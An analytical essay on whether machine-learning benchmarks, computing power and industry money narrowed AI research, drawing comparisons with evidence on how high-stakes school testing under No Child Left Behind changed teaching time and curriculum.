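In an essay, Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the success of benchmarks undeniable but finds it puzzling. Statisticians advise researchers to lock a test set away and use it as little as possible, yet machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and each paper may rest on many unreported trials.

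Mathematics supports the statisticians' advice. Suppose researchers settle on k models in advance and score them all on n test examples. Ignoring constant factors, every measured score should then be within about √(log k / n) of the model's true accuracy. If they look at each score before building the next model, the gap can grow to about √(k/n). With 10,000 examples and 1,000 models, the gap is under 3 percentage points in the first case and can exceed 30 in the second.

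The textbook describes a way to produce such a gap. Someone writes 1,000 programs that answer yes-or-no questions by coin toss and scores them on a test of 10,000 questions. The programs that get more than half right then decide each answer by majority vote. The vote would score about 57% on that test but would still be right only half the time on new questions.

Years of competition on public test sets apparently did not do the same to image recognition. When researchers built new test sets, every model scored lower, but the models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a paper in favour of contests, calls this a deep surprise. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's ranking of models is worth much more than its scores.

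He and others have some idea why the damage was small. Models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so testing 1,000 of them reveals much less about the test set than testing 1,000 independent guesses would. Researchers also tend to ignore any result that does not clearly beat the record, so most scores have little influence on what they build next. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) added in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the coin-tossing trick works far less well when there are many categories, as in ImageNet. According to the textbook, the similarity of models and the indifference to small gains do not explain everything.

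Benchmarks also leave researchers free in almost everything except how results are judged. Hardt's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes a field that has largely followed an "anything goes" principle, with the benchmark as the only check. A record score counts even if the method is ugly, lacks a theory, or comes from unknown researchers. This seems to be the best argument that benchmarks can protect variety, but Hardt does not go that far. He includes the charge that benchmarks encourage narrow research in a list of standard complaints, and says that "all of this is true."

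He also doubts that the luck will last. Contamination can let a worse language model win because its training included more of the test material. He would train every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Large benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. Researchers are also running out of people who can grade the strongest models' answers.

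### Neural networks and their rivals

Critics and supporters of benchmarks both tell the story of how neural networks fell out of fashion and came back. In the 1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. A mathematical function called a kernel lets the boundary curve. Training a support vector machine always finds the best boundary for the chosen settings, whereas the result of training a neural network can depend on where training starts.

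Lotfi and colleagues say that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, that researchers moved to them accordingly, and that this set neural networks aside too early. The scores themselves were much closer than this suggests. Yann LeCun, who designed the LeNet networks, kept the MNIST leaderboard on his own website. In February 1999 its best entries included these:

| Method | Error without altered images | Error with altered images added to training |
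|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, a neural network | 0.95% | 0.8% |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined | not listed | 0.7% |

On 10,000 test digits, chance can easily move an error rate of 1% by a tenth of a point, so this is close to a tie. Kernel methods led for a while in the early 2000s, but a tie followed by a narrow lead hardly explains why so many people abandoned neural networks. Support vector machines had better theory and were easier to train, and neural networks had acquired a bad name. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, another contributor to the collection that Goldblum and colleagues edited, describes "a lot of stigma around deep learning".

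In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with an error of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers who lived through the shift to deep learning, treats 2013 as the first year of the new era, when LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for the field. Wilson thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the shift might have taken many more years, or might still not have happened. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because sceptics had been using ImageNet themselves and could not easily dismiss the result.

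Benchmark results can overturn a field's low opinion of an idea once the idea works, but they are a much poorer guide to whether it will work later. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, about a twentieth as many as the ImageNet contest. An advantage that appears only with large amounts of data could not have shown up on MNIST, however fair the comparison. Someone also had to build the larger test, and ImageNet's creators did so because they wanted scale, not to give neural networks another chance.

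Donoho says that other designs, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have produced the same jump in 2012. If someone had entered one, he thinks, it might have attracted the investment that went to deep learning. His point is that the habits mattered more than the method, but it also supports the critics, because it implies that one year's result can decide which approach gets a decade of money. Eriksson and colleagues note that support vector machines, boosting (which combines many weak classifiers) and Bayesian networks (which represent uncertain causes and effects as a diagram) also lost favour. We cannot tell from today's scores whether any of them is now in the position that neural networks were in around 2000.

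This is another case of an unpopular idea that eventually succeeded, so it cannot show how often researchers are right to reject such ideas because of benchmark results, or how long the ideas take to gain recognition in fields without shared tests. Wilson is grateful to ImageNet, but he complains in the same collection that too many researchers are working on essentially the same thing.

### Teaching to a good test

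In education, the case for using tests to focus effort is called measurement-driven instruction. W. James Popham, a testing specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made it in Phi Delta Kappan in the 1980s. He assumed that teachers would teach whatever a high-stakes test covered, so he thought it sensible to write tests worth teaching to, which would be a cheap way to improve many classrooms at once. For example, teachers can prepare pupils for a state writing test made up of multiple-choice grammar questions without asking them to write a paragraph, but if the test asks for an essay, pupils have to write essays.

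Popham attached conditions. The test must clearly describe the skills it measures, so that teachers can teach those skills rather than the particular questions. The skills must be important, and few enough for teachers to concentrate on. Teachers also need help, including materials that show how to teach each skill.

This partly answers Koretz, who compares a test to a small poll of a large subject. If a test targets a few broad skills and measures all of them, teachers cannot raise scores by skipping some of those skills. But a shorter list of skills leaves more of the curriculum untested, and even an excellent essay test does nothing for history unless the essays are about history. Whether that matters depends on whether good writing lessons help with other subjects or only take time from them. Wayne Au's review of studies of high-stakes testing found some cases in which tests broadened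 what teachers taught.

Popham's argument also depends on the quality of the tests. He later became a prominent critic of American state tests, many of which he thought were of little use for improving teaching. He came to distinguish teaching the body of knowledge a test represents, which he approved of, from drilling its actual questions or close copies of them.

Other supporters value tests mainly for the gaps between groups of pupils that published results can reveal. If 80% of a school's pupils are well off and 85% of them pass, but only 30% of the poorer pupils do, the overall pass rate is still 74%. Without separate figures for each group, parents and officials may not notice the gap. In 2015, when many American parents were keeping their children out of state tests, a group of civil rights organisations that included the NAACP and the National Urban League objected publicly. They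 argued that the tests were the only consistent source of data on such gaps, and that fewer test takers would make them harder to see.

A pass rate also depends on which children a school enrols, so publishing it can shame a school that teaches poor children well. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to publish pupils' progress as well as their results. Public benchmark scores can likewise expose weak AI companies, but they can also help outsiders get noticed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's on reasoning benchmarks, and shares in American technology companies fell sharply. Few investors would have noticed the model without scores they could compare.

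### What would count against this view

The best test of Donoho's claim about speed would compare fields that took up open contests with similar fields that did not but had about the same money and equipment. He does not make that comparison. He estimates that the world's computing power grew perhaps 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began, and that better ways of organising the machines added another 1,000-fold. If progress closely followed computing power in fields with and without contests, his case would be considerably weaker. Hardt's case would be weaker if the order of models on a benchmark changed whenever researchers tried them on a slightly different task, because a record would then be a poor reason to adopt a method.

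Widespread score inflation in schools would be evidence against measurement-driven instruction, as would fewer lessons in untested subjects without lasting gains in the tested ones. Popham could reply that the test was a bad one, but that reply would be unconvincing if the same thing happened with tests that met his conditions, or if states rarely managed to write such tests. The argument for publishing results predicts that weak schools should improve more in places that publish their scores than in similar places that do not.

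## The view that computing power, money and success narrowed the field

AI researchers might have converged on a few methods even without leaderboards. Neural networks work, they suit the chips researchers can buy, large companies can afford to train them, and customers pay for the results. If these are the main causes, changing the benchmarks would do little to widen the field. Most people who stress these causes also blame benchmarks, so the disagreement is mainly about how much each cause matters.

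### Methods that suit the chips

Sara Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" in an essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. Graphics chips can do thousands of them at once, because drawing video games requires similar arithmetic. These chips speed up decision trees much less, because the result of each test in a tree determines the next one. She says that researchers had the main ideas behind deep learning decades before they had machines that could run it well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise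 cats. A year later another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

This may help explain why neural networks lost ground even though they did about as well as their rivals on small tests like MNIST. Few people could afford to train them on anything much larger.

Hooker expects the lottery to matter more as chips become more specialised. Improvements to general-purpose processors used to speed up every program, but AI chips mainly speed up the operations that current networks use most. Chip designers writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today also say modern chips are aimed at the commercial uses of deep networks. Hooker counts the capsule network among the lottery's losers. This image-recognition design is meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, and it runs tolerably on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips.

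Mince and Dinh (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested popular machine-learning software on different kinds of chip and found that it could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved from one kind to another. Such losses make unusual combinations of software and chip harder to use, but the finding does not show how many researchers gave up an idea as a result. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out what people would have achieved with different machines.

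Two ideas borrowed from neuroscience, described in *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022), suggest that chips are only part of the explanation. Real neurons respond only when their inputs change, which saves energy, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed artificial "spiking" networks that do the same. These networks never caught on, apparently because they are difficult to run on standard hardware. Real neurons also transform each input separately before adding the inputs together. In many networks, a programmer could copy this on existing machines by changing a single line of code, but few people have done so, because most researchers care more about performance than about resemblance to the brain.

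Chips also change in response to research. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper about how language researchers should respond to very large models, makes this point against a simple reading of Hooker. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, to give manufacturers a reason to build them. Something similar has already happened with neural networks. The graphics chips of 2012 suited them largely by luck. As deep learning became popular, companies designed chips and free software for it, as Dotan and Milli describe in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), so today's AI chips are partly a result of neural networks' success.

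*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats the lottery as a mixed blessing because it concentrates effort on what people can do now but may delay something better. Its example of a method the lottery may be holding back is text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it instead of writing one word after another. The example is not very convincing, because most text-diffusion models are transformers and run quickly on ordinary graphics chips.

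### The cost of taking part

Until 2012, the computation behind the most notable AI systems doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. It then began to double about every three and a half months, growing more than tenfold a year, according to an OpenAI analysis cited by Dotan and Milli. Universities could not keep up. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand. By 2021, companies' ImageNet models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models. Google spent about $1.5 billion in 2019 on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021.

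The most recent figures come from Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the 95 notable models it lists from 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities jointly made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which counts a model as notable partly for setting records, so industry's share reflects benchmark success as well as money.

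| Measure | Year | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2025 | 92% |
| New AI doctorates in the US and Canada | 2024 | 63% |
| AI papers | 2024 | 11.5% |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers | 2024 | 6% |

Companies dominate the building of models much more than the writing of papers. They hired 21% of new AI doctorates in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, according to Brookings. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post on the Stanford figures, puts the peak at 77% in 2022, before the share fell to 63% two years later. The number of new doctorates rose by 22% over those two years, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia. Companies were therefore hiring about as many people as before.

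Universities produced 68% of AI papers in 2024. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024, although the list may change as recent papers collect citations. Secrecy is a likely reason for the fall, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Klinger and colleagues found that company research covers a narrower range of topics, but if company money has narrowed the field as a whole, it has probably done so mostly by changing what academics work on, since they write most of the papers.

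The cost of computing could either widen or narrow the range of academic research. Emma Strubell and colleagues warned in 2019, in a passage that Dotan and Milli quote, that researchers with good ideas but no access to large-scale computing would have to work on different problems. Companies may neglect some of those problems, in which case the cost adds to the variety of academic research even as it reduces the number of people who can build the largest models. But many academics now study the models that companies release, and the companies decide what those models are.

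### What customers pay for

Commercial demand could narrow research even without benchmarks. A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision, and businesses will pay a great deal for one that works. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after general release. A company with such a product has an obvious reason to assign more of its researchers to coding, regardless of leaderboard results.

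The best models' scores are also now so close that, according to Stanford HAI, companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. Buyers may therefore have more influence over research than they did when one model was clearly ahead.

Demand does not always concentrate effort, though. On Hugging Face, a website where people share models, text generators rose from about 11% of downloads of the top models in late 2022 to 42% three years later, while models that classify or index text lost their large lead. Downloads remained about as concentrated as before, with the three most popular kinds of model accounting for about 80% at both dates.

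Coding is a poor case for telling whether demand or benchmarks narrowed the field. It is profitable, but it is also easy to score and train on, since programmers can run software and see whether it passes its tests. The two causes are easier to tell apart where profit and public benefit diverge. Brookings reports that some economists worry companies will favour systems that replace workers over systems that help them, because replacement may be more profitable. Companies would still have that incentive if benchmarks improved.

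### One design for many jobs

Perhaps researchers converged because they found something better. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two waves of "unification". Around 2015, neural networks largely displaced other methods in research on images and language. Then the transformer spread from translation to images, speech and protein structures, and by 2022 it held the top places on the main leaderboards for most of these tasks. They accept that this brought benefits, such as allowing a researcher who works on images to read a paper about language without special training and borrow its techniques.

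Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that the transformer's rise was simply a victory for the better design. Like Lotfi and colleagues, they think an established method wins partly because researchers have built up software and experience around it. Each decision to stay with neural networks adds to that advantage and makes the next one easier, which they call path dependence. They cite Zhuang Liu and colleagues, who gave an older kind of image network some of the engineering improvements that had come in with transformers and found that it could compete with transformers on large image collections, so part of the transformer's lead in vision had come from improvements that other networks could use.

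Fishman and Hancox-Li also list drawbacks that would remain even if the transformer were the best single design. Scientists trust a result more when they reach it by several different methods, which is harder if only one method has good software. Engineers who believe that one design works everywhere may stop consulting specialists, who know what data to use and can spot a wrong answer. Systems that share a design can also make the same mistakes, so a person wrongly rejected by one employer's system may be rejected by the others too. Fishman and Hancox-Li do not measure how often these problems occur.

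We have better evidence on what happened to researchers who were slow to change. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li studied 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these people's papers at the same conferences until 2022. For each year, they used a language model to compare a person's new papers with their earlier ones and turned the similarity into a persistence score from 0 to 100, which averaged 41. They then looked at how many papers the person published that year and how highly those papers ranked by citations among papers from the same conference and year.

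Persistence had no clear connection with citations before deep learning took off. After 2013, each ten-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with papers ranking 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and reached almost three points by 2022. These comparisons account for lasting differences between researchers and for the number and standing of their co-authors. The declining popularity of older topics explained only about a fifth of the gap. Researchers who had published a lot, and those in long-standing teams, changed direction least.

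The gap is small, and Bao, Lu and Li do not claim to have shown cause and effect. When they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar careers before 2013, the more persistent ones ranked about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their measure also combines changes of method with changes of topic, so someone who began using neural networks on an old problem counts as having moved.

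The study suggests that researchers had a reason to follow the crowd apart from their own benchmark scores, because colleagues increasingly cited work that broke with the past. It also found that the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew closer to those at ICLR, the conference founded for deep learning. But deep learning owed much of its reputation to the ImageNet contest, so benchmarks may still have led to the citations.

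### Complaints older than the race for computing power

Complaints about narrowing began well before 2012, which suggests that computing power and company money were not the only causes. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) criticised the field's reliance on the UCI archive, a free collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Citing a point Pat Langley had made a year earlier, Wagstaff wrote that the archive had tilted research towards classification (choosing a category) and regression (predicting a number) at the expense of other problems. Colleagues also told her that young researchers were not learning how to turn a new problem into something a machine could learn. She presented the paper a few months before a neural network won the ImageNet contest.

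Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, looked at 152 papers from the 2011 ICML conference. Of the 148 that included experiments, 55 used data from the UCI archive, and only one discussed what its results meant for the subject the data came from. Researchers had competed for years to classify the archive's irises and mushrooms, but she could see no effect on botany or mycology. She pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal Machine Learning, had complained in 1992 that researchers reported accuracy on the UCI datasets without regard to any larger task.

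Expensive computing cannot explain this episode. The iris dataset describes 150 flowers with four measurements each, and any computer of the time could handle it. Companies were also much less dominant, and had the leading model on only 26% of the 20 benchmarks that Brookings examined for 2013. So convenient shared data may be enough on its own to skew research.

However, the evidence for the tilt toward classification is thin. Wagstaff gives no count of research topics before and after the archive opened in 1987, and most of the experimental papers in her survey did not use it. Classification is also one of the easiest problems to define, so the archive may have filled with classification data because researchers already preferred it. The survey does document a lack of interest in what the results were for.

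In the UCI years, researchers concentrated on a few kinds of problem but tried a variety of methods on the same small datasets, including decision trees, support vector machines, boosting and Bayesian methods. After 2012 the methods converged too, and computing power seems to have made the most difference to that convergence.

### Scores that money can raise

Dotan and Milli think that benchmarks and computing power reinforced each other. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer-vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins changed the field much less than the ImageNet result of 2012 did. To explain the difference, Dotan and Milli point to the size of ImageNet. Its main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010, while that year's ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and more than 1.4 million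 pictures. They argue that after 2012 researchers came to judge methods mainly where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where neural networks do best.

An invented example shows how this can hide a good idea. Suppose the standard method has an error of 10% on a benchmark, and every tenfold increase in computation cuts a method's error by a fifth. A university group finds a new method that has an error of 7.5% with the same computation. A company spends 100 times as much on the standard method and gets 6.4%. The company tops the leaderboard, although the university's method would have reached 4.8% with the company's budget. Most leaderboards do not show how much computing each entry used, so other researchers conclude that the standard method is better and copy it.

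Something like this seems to have happened in metric learning, which trains systems to judge how alike two things are. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite a study that found very little progress over a decade once it allowed for increased computation. Researchers had given new methods more computing power and more careful tuning than the older methods used for comparison. Each paper seemed to report a better idea because scores rose, but much of the gain came from the extra computing power.

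In the 20 benchmarks Brookings examined, industry's share of the leading models rose from 26% in 2013 to 90% in 2022. High scores help a company attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips, and those chips raise the next scores. Researchers have no natural experiment that changed one part of this cycle and left the rest alone, so the figures are consistent with either money or leaderboards as the starting point.

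## Whether schools taught less of what was not tested

Some American states attached consequences to test scores years before No Child Left Behind required it. Even under the law, states' rules differed so much that a school could fail in one state with results that would have passed in another. Researchers can compare these states to estimate how much testing changed what schools did.

### Hours in the school week

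The American primary school timetable was fairly steady between 1987 and 2003. Federal surveys of teachers in grades 1 to 4 (roughly ages 6 to 10) show about 11 hours a week of English, about five of mathematics, and between two and three each of science and social studies (history, geography and civics).

A few years into the law, the Center on Education Policy (2006), a research group in Washington, surveyed school districts. Chalkbeat's *NCLB taking a toll on arts and music education* reports that 71% of them had reduced at least one subject in primary schools to make room for reading and mathematics, and 22% had reduced music and art. The Center also found that many school leaders credited the law with rising scores. Education Week (2006) reported that some pupils skipped certain subjects entirely to get a double period of reading or mathematics. Some districts thought this necessary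 for children who had fallen behind, while others worried that it made school less interesting.

The Center on Education Policy's next survey asked 349 districts for weekly minutes of instruction by subject. *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports that 62% of districts had added time for English or mathematics since 2001–02, and that 44% had done so while cutting time for something else. Districts that reduced social studies went from an average of 239 minutes a week to 164, and those that reduced science went from 226 to 152.

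The two surveys probably counted cuts differently, because the share of districts making cuts is very unlikely to have fallen from 71% to 44% in a single year while the law's penalties were reaching more schools. Officials were also comparing their timetables with those of several years earlier, in a study of the law's effects, so some may have blamed the law for changes they would have made anyway. Neither survey had a comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

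Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, used better data, from the federal Schools and Staffing Survey. In 1993–94, 1999–2000, 2003–04 and 2007–08, the survey asked teachers how many hours they spent on each subject, so teachers did not have to remember an old timetable or say what they thought had caused a change.

The law applied everywhere, so no state could serve as an untouched comparison. But Illinois, Texas and a number of other states had set up similar accountability systems in the 1990s, and the law changed much less for them than for states that had none, so Dee and colleagues compared the two groups. If the share of time spent on reading and mathematics rose by one percentage point in the early states and by five points in the others, the estimated effect of the law would be four points. A recession or a new fashion in teaching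 would not distort the result as long as it affected both groups equally. Dee and colleagues also allowed for trends already under way and for how many years each state had gone without a system of its own.

By 2007–08 the law had raised the share of core teaching time that went to reading and mathematics by 3.6 percentage points. The share fell by 1.7 points for science and 1.9 for social studies, while the total time for the four subjects barely changed. The fourth column of the table averages the reported changes over all districts, by multiplying the share of districts that reported a change by their average change. The last column converts the estimates by Dee and colleagues into minutes, using the 21.8 hours a week that teachers spent on the four subjects in 1999–2000.

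| Subject | Districts reporting a change | Average change there (minutes a week) | Spread over all districts | Estimate from Dee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% added time | +141 | +82 | +30 |
| Mathematics | 45% added time | +89 | +40 | +17 |
| Social studies | 36% cut time | −76 | −27 | −25 |
| Science | 28% cut time | −75 | −21 | −22 |
| Recess | 20% cut time | −50 | −10 | not measured |
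| Art and music | 16% cut time | −57 | −9 | not measured |
| Physical education | 9% cut time | −40 | −4 | not measured |

The two sources nearly agree on science and social studies, which each lost about a seventh of their time by Dee and colleagues' estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because their method leaves out any cuts that the early states had already made. The sources disagree about how much time schools added to English and mathematics. By the districts' answers, schools added 122 minutes a week to those subjects but cut only 71 minutes from others. Some schools may have lengthened the day, but officials probably also overstated the added time.

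The better study also has weaknesses. It covers only teachers who taught several subjects to one class. Its estimate for science is barely statistically significant, and its estimate for mathematics is not significant. The law also appears to have raised household incomes when analysed by the same method, which suggests that other things were changing in those states. The results for teaching time held up, however, when Dee and colleagues adjusted for income. In schools with many poor pupils, social studies lost more time (3.5 points), which fits Berliner's argument about poor children, but science lost less.

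There is less evidence on art and music. Dee and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that 90% of primary teachers reported no change in time for the arts between 2004–05 and 2006–07. Cuts were more common in schools that had missed their targets. The period studied began three years after the law passed, so the study would have missed any cuts schools made immediately.

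Pressure also varied from school to school. *Under Pressure* (Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, 2011) made use of quirks in the states' rules that caused some of this variation. In 2003 about 1% of schools missed their targets in Iowa and 82% in Florida, and states' failure rates had little to do with their pupils' scores on the national assessment. One reason was that each state decided how many pupils a group needed before its results counted. Disabled pupils counted as a separate group in 7% of schools in Arizona and 61% in Massachusetts.

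Reback and colleagues used each school's earlier scores and mix of pupils to estimate its chance of meeting its targets. They classed 69% of schools as safe, 21% as on the margin and 10% as very likely to fail. They compared schools on the margin with similar schools that were safe because their state was more lenient.

Teachers in schools on the margin between passing and failing were 4 percentage points less likely to have taught any science in the previous week. In schools that were very likely to fail, they were 10 points less likely to have taught science and 6 points less likely to have taught social studies. Across all schools, about 63% of teachers had taught science that week. The version of the study published in 2014 found larger drops. Teachers answered in the autumn, months before the tests, so last-minute cramming does not explain the drops. Reback and colleagues also found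 no sign that specialist science teachers made up the difference.

All of these schools were subject to the law, so the study measures only the added effect of being in danger. Together with the comparison of states, it is good evidence that testing pressure cut time for untested subjects. The average school's cut was far smaller than the 75 minutes a week that some districts reported.

### What teachers did with the time

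Hours of instruction do not show how teachers used a lesson. The broadest source on that is *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007), which combined 49 American studies based mainly on interviews and classroom observation. Au recorded whether each study found that teachers had changed what they taught, how they organised it and how they ran the class. Two colleagues independently coded ten of the studies and agreed with him about 89% of the time.

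| What changed | Studies reporting narrower teaching | Studies reporting broader teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 34 covered less | 14 covered more |
| Organisation of knowledge | 24 broke it into test-sized pieces | 10 connected it more |
| Teaching style | 32 had more lecturing | 6 had more pupil-led work |

Some studies found changes both in how tested subjects were taught and in which subjects were taught. One teacher in Massachusetts said of writing lessons, "We're teaching them how to follow a format," and compared the result to painting by numbers. In a Colorado study, a teacher said that the district had told staff to concentrate on reading, writing and mathematics, so science and social studies were not taught.

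Narrower content, fragmented knowledge and more lecturing tended to occur together. Of the 28 studies that reported changes of all three kinds, 21 found this combination and six found the opposite on all three. Au attributes the difference largely to the design of the tests. New York's history examination, for example, included an essay in which pupils had to interpret historical documents, so teachers had to teach them to weigh evidence. Teachers in Minnesota said that their state's tests were well designed and did not lead them to rely on drill. A study of writing tests in five states found that the poorly designed ones led teachers to drill pupils in a formula for a five-paragraph essay.

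These results support Popham's claim that a good test can be worth teaching to, but they also suggest that such tests were uncommon. They provide less evidence about untested subjects. Most of the broadening came from teachers adding reading and writing skills, or test-specific material, to their lessons. In one study that Au counted as showing both broader and narrower content, social studies teachers added writing practice because their state tested writing but not social studies. Their pupils may have learned to write better while covering less history.

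The counts are not estimates of how many classrooms narrowed what they taught. Researchers who study the effects of testing in schools are more likely to choose places where something has changed, and Au says this skews his results. Only two of the 49 studies found no change at all. He also could not always tell whether teachers had changed their lessons all year or only in the weeks before the test. The link between narrow tests and narrow teaching is probably more reliable than the totals.

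The evidence is mixed on whether drill puts children off school, as critics often claim. Pupils in the schools that Reback and colleagues classed as on the margin reported enjoying mathematics more than pupils in safe schools did, by about 0.15 standard deviations. The two groups enjoyed reading about equally, and pupils in the marginal schools were no more anxious about tests. Dee and colleagues found that teachers in the states most affected by the law reported fewer problems with absence, lateness and apathy, but the improvement disappeared in a simpler comparison that ignored earlier trends.

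### Learning in subjects without a test

Pupils can have fewer science lessons without learning less science. Better readers get more from a science textbook, and a school worried about its results may work harder in every subject.

Reback and colleagues could check this for science because a federal study had been following a national sample of children since kindergarten. The children took tests in reading, mathematics and science in third grade, just after the law passed, and again in fifth grade. Nothing depended on the results, so schools had no reason to prepare children for the tests. Fifth-graders in schools on the margin scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in reading than similar children in safe schools. The differences in mathematics (0.04 higher) and science (0.05 higher) were small enough to be due to chance. So there is no sign that science suffered, even though teachers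 in schools on the margin were less likely to teach it.

One explanation is that the schools were putting in more effort overall. In these schools, new, untenured teachers of tested grades and subjects worked about four hours a week longer than similar colleagues who taught untested ones. Dee and colleagues also found that the law raised spending by about $570 per pupil in the states it affected most. The two-task model allows for a rise in total effort. But the children had been under the law for only about two years, and a test in fifth grade could not detect the harm that Berliner expects by tenth grade.

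The strongest evidence that untested subjects can gain comes from India. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an experiment in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. The experiment randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on the whole school's improvement, 100 to bonuses based on the improvement of each teacher's own pupils, and 100 to no bonuses. Bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's salary and depended only on scores in mathematics and Telugu, the local language.

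| Subject | Counted towards the bonus? | Gain after two years (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 |
| Telugu | Yes | 0.17 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |

Because the researchers assigned schools at random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain these results. In the second year the schools knew that pupils would also sit tests in science and social studies, so some teachers may have prepared for them even without a reward. But in the first year the schools had only a week's notice, and scores in those subjects improved that year too.

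Pupils whose Telugu and mathematics scores rose more than expected also did better in science and social studies. The link was usually stronger for Telugu, as we would expect if poor reading was holding children back in every subject. Nearly 60% of rural Indian children aged 6 to 14 could not read at second-grade level.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman offer two reasons why bonuses might do less damage in India than elsewhere. First, an earlier national study had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching, so a small reward could produce a lot of new effort without taking any from other subjects. In the experiment, the bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers did more when they were present. Second, exam preparation is so central to Indian schooling that good teaching and teaching for the test may not be very different. An American primary school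 that already fills its day has less slack, and most of its pupils can read. Two American experiments with bonuses, in New York and Tennessee, did not raise scores even in the tested subjects, so they do little to show whether the Indian result would carry over.

Until 2009, 11-year-olds in England sat national tests in English, mathematics and science. The government then dropped the science test for most pupils and kept the other two. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, reported in 2013 that some primary schools had made science a lower priority since the test ended. In the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests samples of pupils in many countries, the science score of England's nine- and ten-year-olds fell from 542 in 2007 to 529 in 2011, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Their mathematics score hardly changed.

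This fits the critics' account, because the score fell in the subject that lost its test. But this is one fall in one country, and science recovered without the test, scoring 537 in 2019 and then 556 in 2023, which was higher than when every school had to test the subject. A new national curriculum also arrived in 2014, so it is hard to tell how much of either change was due to testing.

### Pupils near the pass mark

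In the early 2000s the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings studied a Texas primary school where teachers sorted pupils into those who were sure to pass, those who had no realistic chance and those who might pass with extra help. The teachers gave most of the help to the last group. Neal and Schanzenbach's slides *Left Behind by Design* (2012) quote a similar account from the press: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."

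In *Left Behind By Design* (2007), Neal and Schanzenbach looked for the effect in test scores from Chicago, which introduced its own accountability system in 1996 and came under the federal law six years later. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils made no gains, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. They concluded that the choice of pass mark decides how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities.

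The weakest pupils in Chicago did no worse than before, but they missed out on the improvement that others made. That improvement was on the high-stakes tests, so it may not mean that the others had learned more.

In a survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, teachers in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania also reported giving particular attention to pupils near the mark, whom American teachers call "bubble kids". Reback and colleagues found that this was more common in schools on the margin than in safe ones.

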